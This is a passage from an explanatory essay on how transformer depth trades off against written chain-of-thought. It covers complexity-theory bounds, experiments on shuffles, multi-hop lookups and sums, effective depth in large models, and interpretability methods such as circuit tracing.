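A wide model can use a shortcut called doubling, in which it works out where two slips lead from every locker, then four, then eight. Six rounds cover 64 slips. This takes 600 lookups instead of 64, but the model does 100 at a time, so it needs 24 layers, whereas following the slips one at a time takes 64 tokens or 256 layers. Doubling also takes more working space. A position can't attend to later positions, so the one that holds locker 7's slip can't read a slip listed later in the prompt. One solution is to copy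 the whole table, about 700 bits, into the vector at the last position and do the doubling there. For a table with a million entries, that vector would have to hold about 20 million bits.

### Where extra layers win

Merrill told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought might not be the most efficient way around the limits of a single pass. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied an alternative in which depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a constant number of layers.

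They proved that this is enough to track shuffles. The network first combines neighbouring shuffles, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This doesn't require the objects' starting arrangement, because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. The network then combines the pairs into groups of four, and after six rounds it has reduced 64 shuffles to one. For a model whose layers all have their own weights, the construction takes 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up.

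| Shuffles | Layers, with no writing | Tokens, writing the order after each shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 262,144 | 77 | 262,144 |

The written method works at any of these lengths with the same small number of layers. A model could write fewer tokens by handling several shuffles per pass, but if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the number of tokens must still grow faster than log *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as a polynomial in *n*, so under the same assumption, replacing the written steps with extra width would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial.

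Parallel work helps even more with searching a network of links. Suppose each locker may hold several slips, and the question is whether any route leads from locker 41 to locker 27. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction starts by recording, for every pair of lockers, whether one links directly to the other. It then finds routes of at most two slips by checking whether each pair is linked directly or through a locker in between. Joining two of those routes gives a route of at most four slips, so the maximum length doubles each round. Each round checks every middle locker at once. With 128 lockers, seven rounds are enough, and the whole construction takes 32 layers. A model that wrote down one newly reached locker at a time might need 127 tokens.

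The construction needs few layers, but for *n* lockers it adds *n*³ blank tokens to the prompt as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 lockers. It also requires some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary chat models don't have. By the same formula, an 80-layer model could handle about 2.1 billion lockers, but it would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

Other problems seem to have no parallel shortcut. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit and checking whether a set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent are among the hardest problems in P. A model can solve them with a polynomial number of written steps. Unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which theorists doubt, solving them without writing would require the number of layers to grow faster than any power of log *n*, where *n* is the input length.

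### What one missing layer costs

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer can't reliably do two lookups in sequence when the tables are larger than the layer's parameters, and that repeated lookups require a chain of thought whose length grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the lookup results to models with any fixed number of layers, again without relying on an unproven conjecture.

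They designed a task that blocks doubling. In the locker analogy, each step uses a separate bank of lockers, and each locker holds slips in several colours. The prompt lists the banks in reverse order and gives the colour to follow at each step only at the end. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, information about the colours can't reach the positions that store the banks. Those positions can't usefully combine lookups in advance, so the model has to work through the steps in order at the end of the prompt.

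For a task with *L* steps, a model with *L* + 1 layers is enough, and its size needs to grow only as a power of log *n*. With only *L* layers, the model's width must grow as a power of *n*. A one-layer model can also solve the task if it writes *L* tokens. If tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, the banks could take the colours into account, doubling would work again, and the number of layers would need to grow only with log *L*.

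The theorem matters more as a proof about growth than as a limit on real models. It rules out an *L*-layer model when the product of the number of attention heads, the length of each head's vectors and the bits per number is at most *n* to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ. For two layers, the power is 1/256. With a million-token prompt, this excludes only models whose product is below about 1.06, and every working model exceeds that.

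### What the theorems take for granted

Most of the other limits depend on unproved assumptions that certain complexity classes differ. Li and colleagues proved that transformers of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve everything in TC⁰. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, such transformers could track shuffles of any length in one pass, so in theory they would not need written steps for that task.

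AI systems have recently settled several old questions about what computers can do efficiently, so it is risky to rely on an assumption just because experts have long believed it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. Ryan Williams of MIT, who is helping to organise an independent review, told AFP that he had long doubted the hypothesis (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two companies proved that VP and VNP differ, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

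Neither result separates TC⁰ from NC¹. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a third result that doesn't either. In an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed an argument that circuits need slightly more than *n* gates, by a factor of a power of log *n*, to check a list for duplicates. Specialists have not yet confirmed the argument. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require ruling out fixed-depth circuits of every polynomial size, including *n*¹⁰⁰.

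The results also depend on how theorists idealise a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists choices that can change them, including numerical precision and how the model attends, encodes positions and rescales vectors. For example, if each attention head reads from only one position, the model can't tell whether an item appears an odd or even number of times in a long list. That limit no longer applies if heads can average over many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's written-step constructions use averaging heads and a slightly modified rescaling step.

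The standard limits show only that no model of fixed depth gets every case right. A model might still handle special cases well, as Daniel Hsu of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies average accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. One of its tasks uses the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For long random sequences of these shuffles, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This result is much stronger than a worst-case limit, but it still assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

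A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, though it sometimes finds something close. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the same shuffles and found that doubling the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their construction. In six-layer models, doubling the width let the model track only about seven more shuffles. By their fitted formulas, 24 layers can track about 313 shuffles, and a six-layer model would need vectors of nearly 700 trillion numbers to match that. The widest model they trained had vectors of 1,024 numbers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites an experiment in which small transformers learned to find paths by keeping, for each point in a network, a set of reachable points that grew exponentially with depth.

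In other cases, training fails to find a solution that the layers could carry out. A study by He and colleagues tested models on a task that mixes shuffles of four objects with addition on a five-hour clock. A fixed-depth solution exists, but without written steps the models were right only a quarter of the time at length 128. They had learned the parts that amount to counting and guessed the rest.

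He and colleagues also trained models to write down only some of the intermediate results on the five-object task, and every model that skipped any did no better than guessing. Yet four-layer models that received feedback on every intermediate result could track about 30 shuffles in one pass. A model may therefore need to write down more steps than its number of layers requires because training didn't teach it to use those layers.

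### Necessary writing can still be unreadable

He and colleagues prove that any accuracy above a task's ceiling depends on what the chain of thought contains. If someone replaces the chain with filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below, regardless of how the model was trained. Their small models solved every five-object problem with a chain of thought, at lengths up to 128. With the chain replaced, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. The filler had as many tokens as the original chain, so the drop came from losing the chain's contents.

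For tasks that have no parallel shortcut, this supports the architectural half of Korbak and colleagues' safety argument. The argument is weaker for tasks that doubling can compress and for short chains of thought, which a wide enough network could in principle replace.

A model can need its written steps even if people can't understand them. As He and colleagues point out, their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable by humans. They also prove that a circuit of fixed depth can always get the answer from the question and the finished chain as accurately as the model does. But that circuit can be the model's own last pass, which may rely on conventions that no person knows.

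The constructions in the proofs are hard to read. Li and colleagues' model writes a string of zeros and ones, and the meaning of each digit depends on a circuit diagram stored in the network's position vectors. Someone with the diagram could check every gate, but to anyone else the digits would look arbitrary, even though the model needs to write them to solve the problem. The same theorems would hold for a model that added ten to every number it wrote, because they limit how much information passes through the tokens and how often, regardless of what the tokens mean to a human reader.

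## How trained models divide the work

The theorems show where layers and written steps can substitute for each other, but training determines which a model uses. A trained model may do work in its layers that it could have written down, and it may write out steps that its layers could have handled. This is easiest to see in small models trained from scratch on one task, because researchers control the data, the number of layers and the form of the written steps.

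### Planning that never reaches the text

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran an early test of whether writing makes up for missing layers. They generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school with several kinds of classroom. Each training solution worked out the required quantities one sentence at a time. The models followed the design of GPT-2 and had between 4 and 20 layers. The researchers gave longer vectors to the models with fewer layers to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. They then repeated the experiment with models about twice as large.

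| Layers | Average accuracy, smaller models | Average accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

In the smaller models, going from 4 layers to 8 raised accuracy by 18 points, while going from 8 to 20 added less than 4. Although every model wrote out its steps, this did not make up for having only four layers. The gap was widest on long problems. After training on problems of up to 21 operations, the larger 4-layer model solved 27% of 32-operation problems with the question at the end. A 20-layer model with about half as many parameters solved 87%.

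The written solutions didn't show how the models decided what to calculate. Suppose a problem defines X as 3 + 2, E as 3 + X and Y as X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution skips E. The models nearly always gave the shortest solution, so they had to work out which quantities mattered before writing about them. Ye and colleagues checked this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's vectors. Before the model had written anything, a probe could predict with about 95% accuracy or higher whether the answer depended on a given quantity. In a 20-layer model, vectors from the lower layers were enough for quantities close to the question. For quantities up to eight links away, the probe was more accurate with vectors from higher layers. The model seems to trace the dependencies backwards from the question, layer by layer.

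Ye and colleagues point out that a model would need fewer layers if its training solutions also spelled out this planning. Written steps can replace layers only for work that the model has learned to write down, and ordinary solutions to maths problems rarely include the planning. When the models wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had already marked that quantity as necessary in roughly half to five-sixths of cases. A reader of the solution would see the unnecessary step but not the mistake in the vectors that caused it.

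### About one layer for each unwritten lookup

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) removed the written steps. They trained GPT-2-style models on made-up facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each lookup needed to answer such a question is called a hop. The prompt did not repeat the facts, and the model had to answer with a single name. In one test, they varied only the number of layers and used enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

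| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed three layers to get above 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four hops. Yao and colleagues call this test preliminary, but their experiment inside a 12-layer model supports the result. They replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the strongest effect at the first layer. Changing the second mattered mainly at the second and third layers, and later people mattered at higher layers still. The model followed the chain upwards through its layers, much as the deep model in the locker example does, but it used roughly one layer per lookup instead of four.

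Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must eventually grow with the number of hops. But for a model of this width with 16-bit numbers, their formula allows more than a million hops per layer, so the experiments are much better evidence about practical models than the theorem is.

Training data limited the models more than the number of layers did. With 500 people and 20 relations, the 12-layer model needed 20,000 training questions to learn two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. On a smaller set of facts, larger GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as many questions as the 12-layer one. The researchers traced this need for data to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 training questions.

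A model may have enough layers to carry out a chain of hidden steps and still be unable to do so. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants the steps in writing, but a limit set by the architecture would be more reassuring, because more training data might remove this one without any change to the model's depth.

### The best number of written steps

If a model with more layers can do more in each pass, it should need fewer written steps. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on long sums. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 contains six additions, which a model can do in six written steps or in two steps of three additions each. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with five to nine layers on solutions of different lengths, then told the models how many additions to do per step.

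In one of their experiments, the sums had 24 additions.

| Written steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that every step is equally likely to contain a mistake and that any mistake ruins the answer. On those assumptions, a step with five additions was no more likely to contain a mistake than a step with one. This is probably because the model also copied out the rest of the sum at each step, so every extra step gave it another chance to copy something wrongly.

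Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let σ be the chance of setting up a step wrongly and *E* the chance of getting its result wrong. The chance that all *N* steps are right is then

[(1 − σ)(1 − *E*)]ᴺ

Splitting the work into more steps makes each one easier, which lowers *E*, but more steps then have to go right. A more capable model can take larger steps before *E* rises much, so its best *N* is smaller. In the experiments, too, the best number of steps fell as the number of layers rose, at every difficulty. Longer sums needed more steps, and the best solutions to them also had more additions in each step.

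The researchers found a similar trend in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They generated 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 difficult competition problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports that accuracy peaks at a certain length across a range of logic and tracking tasks. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that the best length for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters rises from grade-school problems to the hardest competition ones.

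Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) give a different reason for the peak. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, they treat each step as a choice among *m* options and argue that its error grows as *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible answers and *d* is 4. The error of choosing directly is then proportional to the square root of 10,000, which is 100. Two successive choices among 100 options give 10 + 10 = 20, and four choices among 10 options give about 13. But 14 choices between two options give about 20, so beyond some point extra steps increase the error.

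This formula includes neither the number of layers nor the difficulty of carrying out a step. Nadgir and colleagues also reject the idea that a harder problem is just one with a longer solution. In their theory, the maximum gain from written steps depends on the number of possible answers and on *d*. If they are right, a model's best length reflects both the structure of the task and the capacity of the model's layers, and neither can be inferred from the other.

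### Separating layers from size

Adding a layer to a standard transformer also adds parameters, unless the designer shrinks another part of the model. Experiments on depth differ in how they handle this.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, word problems | Layers, with width changing in the opposite direction | Parameters (roughly) and training problems |
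| Yao and colleagues, unwritten hops | Layers and therefore parameters | Width and, for each number of hops, training data |
| Wu and colleagues, sums | Layers and therefore parameters | Width and other settings |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Parameters, width and, between most sizes, layers | Model family and test problems |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, shuffles | Layers in one test, width in another | Task |

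Ye and colleagues best isolate the effect of depth. Their wide 4-layer model had twice as many parameters as the narrow 20-layer one and still did far worse, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the gap. Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiment also suggests that width is a poor substitute for depth, since extra width helped very little. But neither experiment measured how much written reasoning suits a model of a given depth.

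Wu and colleagues measured this, but their nine-layer model had 80% more parameters in its layers than their five-layer one. A five-layer model with longer vectors would have been a useful control. The Qwen2.5 result is even weaker evidence about depth, because the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as width or training. There is good evidence that capable models do best with fewer written steps, but the evidence that layers are the cause comes mainly from very small networks doing sums.

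### How much of their depth do large models use?

Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to a model's output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied it mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. As the model processed grade-school maths problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how the output of later layers changed.

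Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of the later computation. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, though it still affected the prediction for the current token. The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping second-half layers made almost no difference there, except for a few at the very top. Layers in the second half mostly refine the choice of the next token and produce few intermediate results that later tokens use.

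If a model solved harder problems by chaining more steps inside its layers, it should use more of its depth on them. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in harder competition problems or in questions with more hops. They also trained simple conversions between the vectors of a shallower Qwen model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end. Deeper models still generally scored better in a comparison of 132 open models, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of scale.

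In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) asked whether training a model to reason at length changes how it uses its layers. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long written solutions from its R1 reasoning model. The two versions of each model have the same layers and number of parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of training.

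Hu and colleagues used several measures. One compares the direction of what each layer adds to the residual stream with the direction of the running total. Layers in the middle of the network tend to cancel parts of the total, while higher layers tend to strengthen it. The researchers count the layers up to the change from cancelling to strengthening. They also apply the logit lens at every layer to find where the early prediction gets close to the final one. The table shows both measures on problems from a high-school maths competition.

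| Parameters | Layers | Change of direction, base model | Change of direction, long-reasoning model | Prediction settles, base model | Prediction settles, long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 46 | 59 | 57 |

Training on long solutions moved these points by two layers at most. The models became better at hard problems while doing about the same kind of work in each pass, so Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning over longer text. Effective depth also changed little between everyday language questions and competition maths.

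The measures are rough. In the largest base model, one puts the transition at layer 46 and the other at layer 59, so the idle share of the network could be a quarter or almost nothing. For the smallest long-reasoning model on grade-school problems, the second measure gives an effective depth of 1, while the other two measures give 16 and 23. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. The long-reasoning models in the study also learned by imitation, and models that learned to reason through trial and error might use their layers differently.

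These findings seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose models followed a chain neatly from layer to layer. Training data may explain the difference. Those models trained on up to 2 million questions that they could answer only by chaining lookups, and ordinary text gives a model much less practice of that kind. If training data is the reason, large models use their depth poorly because of how developers have trained them, and different training could change that. Astra outdid earlier OpenAI models of similar stated depth on MBaert's arithmetic test, which may be an early sign of such a change.

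### Moving written steps into the layers

Developers can also train a model to stop writing steps that it used to write. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber start with a model that writes out its reasoning and gradually remove the written steps as training continues, so that the model's layers have to do that reasoning instead.

Gradual training made a large difference in Yao and colleagues' experiments too, although their models never wrote any steps. A model trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop needed 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. The circuits for the first lookups formed early in training, and the later stages built on them.

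A model can also absorb steps without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues took a small model that had learned solutions of several lengths in equal proportion and trained it further on sums of 24 additions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. Over 40 rounds of training, the model came to favour the five-step solution, which was the most accurate. This solution shows five running totals instead of the 24 that would appear with one addition per step. The other 19 either stayed in the vectors or, if the layers added several numbers in parallel, were never computed.

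The same researchers saw average response length fall when they used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. DeepSeek's R1, however, wrote increasingly long reasoning as its reinforcement learning progressed. Training may remove steps smaller than the model needs and add exploration and checking where these improve the answer, which would explain both results. A single run could do both, so the total length would not show how much work had moved from the written reasoning into the layers.

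The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a model can do internally instead of writing them down, but a reader may be unable to see a substantial part of the reasoning well before the model reaches that limit.

### Which written steps does the answer depend on?

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written steps by removing some of them. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, to add lists of small positive and negative numbers. In one condition the model wrote a running total after each number, and in another it answered immediately. In a third, it saw the first two or four running totals from its own earlier solution and had to give the final sum without writing anything else.

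| Numbers in the list | No running totals | First two totals | First four totals | All totals written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 45.8% | – | 100% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 75.0% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 57.6% |

The two middle columns include only problems that the model had solved when it wrote everything out. Even so, a partial set of totals was nearly useless for long lists. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that accuracy stays low until the model has room for as many written steps as the task requires.

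A 32-layer model given four numbers and the first two totals had only two additions left, but it got the answer right less than half the time. A fixed number of layers can in theory add a list of any length, so the model probably needed its written steps because of what it had learned, not because it ran out of layers. Another model with the same architecture and more practice at adding without written steps might not need them.

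In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues cut a correct solution short and had the model finish it. When adding 32 numbers, the model got the answer wrong 53% of the time if the cut came in the first 15% of the solution and 12% of the time if it came in the last 30%. They conclude that early steps are more critical. But an early cut also left the model with at least 29 additions to redo, compared with at most 10 after a late cut, so the result may show only that long sums are harder than short ones.

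Their third experiment used human-written solutions to grade-school problems. The researchers deleted the first three steps of each solution and kept only problems that the model had answered correctly with the full solution. When they removed the question and asked the model to find the answer in the remaining text, it was right at least 97.6% of the time, since the later steps usually contained the answer. When they included the question and had the model solve the problem again from the incomplete solution, accuracy fell to between 77% and 80%. The early steps were therefore redundant for finding the answer in the text but useful for solving the problem. A deletion test measures how much a model depends on a step under particular instructions, and the result may not apply to the model's normal use.

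### Why length is a poor measure

Counting tokens is the simplest way to estimate how much reasoning a model does in writing, but the estimate is rough because a long chain of thought may contain mistakes, repeated checks and abandoned attempts as well as steps that the answer depends on.

*Don't Overthink it* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times and compared the shortest attempt with the longest. On competition maths, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B was 63.4% accurate in its shortest attempts, which averaged 7,083 tokens, and 28.9% accurate in its longest, which averaged 19,098. DeepSeek's R1, with 670 billion parameters, scored 83.3% in its shortest attempts and 58.9% in its longest, which used almost twice as many tokens. The question and the number of layers were the same in each comparison, so the extra tokens could not have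 been steps that the answer required.

Wrong attempts contained more signs of backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively". A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's reasoning used such words an average of 95 times in correct maths solutions and 352 times in incorrect ones. Attempts were often long because the model was stuck. Training on short solutions improved accuracy much less than choosing the shortest attempt did. A model trained on short solutions scored 57.9% on the maths tests, against 56.0% for one trained on long solutions to the same questions. Most of the accuracy gap between short and long attempts therefore probably exists because attempts that go smoothly are shorter, not because length itself does harm.

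Length does carry some information when the questions differ. Nemotron used 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the maths questions as on the easiest third. On the hardest third of a set of science questions, correct attempts were no shorter than incorrect ones. Models also often write much more than they need to. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that each question has a minimum number of tokens below which a model fails, and that prompting for brevity falls far short of the best achievable balance between length and accuracy. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training a model to prefer shorter responses reduced their length while accuracy stayed fairly high.

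The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Sol may carry out within its layers some of the steps that Luna has to write down, as the deep model does in the locker example. Luna may also make more mistakes and use the extra tokens to find and correct them. OpenAI has not published how many layers either model has.

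If Luna writes down results that Sol keeps in its vectors, Luna's longer text shows more of the computation behind the answer. If the extra tokens are mostly failed attempts, they may show what Luna considered but add little about how it reached its answer. A token count can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it would help to delete or change parts of both models' written reasoning and see which changes affect the answer.

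## How hard it is to explain what happens inside the layers

Between one written token and the next, a model's reasoning consists of vectors. To explain it, researchers have to work out which parts of the network turned each vector into the next, and they call this work mechanistic interpretability. They started with one-layer networks and found that even a single layer contains more than a person can take in, so depth is not the only obstacle.

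### One layer

Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers that had attention but no feedforward networks. A model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it can store how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

One layer adds patterns of three tokens. An attention head can connect an earlier "keep" with a current "in" and make "mind" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues calculated these patterns directly from the weights and found that each head combines two separate tables, one for which earlier token to attend to and one for how that token changes the prediction. Because the tables are separate, the effect of "keep" on the next word doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also mistakenly make "keep … in bay"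 and "keep … at mind" more likely.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database, which works in a known way but contains more than anyone can hold in their head. The difficulty comes entirely from size, because the model has no chain of steps to untangle.

### Two layers

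With two layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A two-layer model can predict "Sally" with a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues named the induction head. This mechanism relies on attention, in which each position produces a query, which describes what to attend to, and a key, which describes what the position contains. A head attends most strongly to positions whose keys best match the query.

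1. At "Sally", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer produces a query for positions that come just after "Aunt".
3. The key at "Sally" includes the copied information, so it matches the query.
4. The head copies "Sally" to the current position, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

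A single layer can't do this, because its keys come straight from the tokens, and the token "Sally" carries no record of the word before it. To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of language couldn't help with this text, but the heads still attended to the right places. An induction head could also do a locker lookup if the prompt listed each locker number just before the number on its slip. It would find the earlier "41" and copy the number after it.

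The second layer made the model more capable and harder to explain. It added less difficulty than it could have, because most heads did not build on one another and could be read as further tables of three-token patterns. But the study left out feedforward networks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and which Elhage and colleagues had much less success explaining. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, later strategies that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones by 2024 and 2025, and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed.

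### Tracing a circuit through a large model

Many of the thousands of neurons in a feedforward network seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to assign a meaning to each neuron, as researchers had hoped to do. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked around this problem by building a more readable stand-in for the network. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose depth Anthropic has not published. It has five stages:

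1. The researchers train a replacement for the feedforward networks, made of units called features. Training rewards the features for reproducing the original networks' outputs and for being active rarely. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.
2. For a particular prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, so that the two give exactly the same output.
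3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. A diagram of all these contributions is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the parts that matter least. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but what remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then label features by hand and group similar ones together.
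5. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on a question that takes two steps. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" without writing anything in between. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one.

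Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku worked out the state as a step toward the answer, and it shows that researchers can sometimes recover an intermediate result that the model never wrote down.

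Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there the graphs explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How errors build up across layers

Depth causes some of these failures, because each layer of the replacement works from the slightly wrong output of the layer before it, and the errors compound. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without error terms, the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

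The error terms correct the output for one exact prompt, but they don't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same small change to a vector in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The agreement fell with every further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. As a hypothetical example, if each layer preserved 98% of the agreement, 78% would be left after 12 layers and only 38% after 48.

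This favours a shallow model that writes out its reasoning. A written token is visible and known exactly, so an explanation of the next pass can start from it instead of from an approximate account of the earlier layers. The next pass can also use vectors from earlier positions, but no chain of approximations inside the network can have more steps than the network has layers.

Counting layers may exaggerate the problem, though, because layers often repeat work. Ameisen and colleagues completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of replacement model. When each feature could write only to its own layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. When features could write to every later layer, those seven collapsed into features at layer 1. On an example about capitals, letting features write to every later layer shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to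 2.3. Many layers in the path were apparently just strengthening a signal, which fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that deeper models tend to spread similar work over more layers. The shorter graph is easier to read but can mislead. In the original model, Copenhagen and Denmark features might reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph would hide that.

The method also fails in a way that has little to do with depth. It keeps attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended there. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. On the Aunt Sally text, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared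 earlier. It doesn't show the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had explained in a two-layer model. The method would probably fail in the same way on the locker problem at any depth, since each lookup consists mostly of choosing where to attend.

### Turning vectors into words

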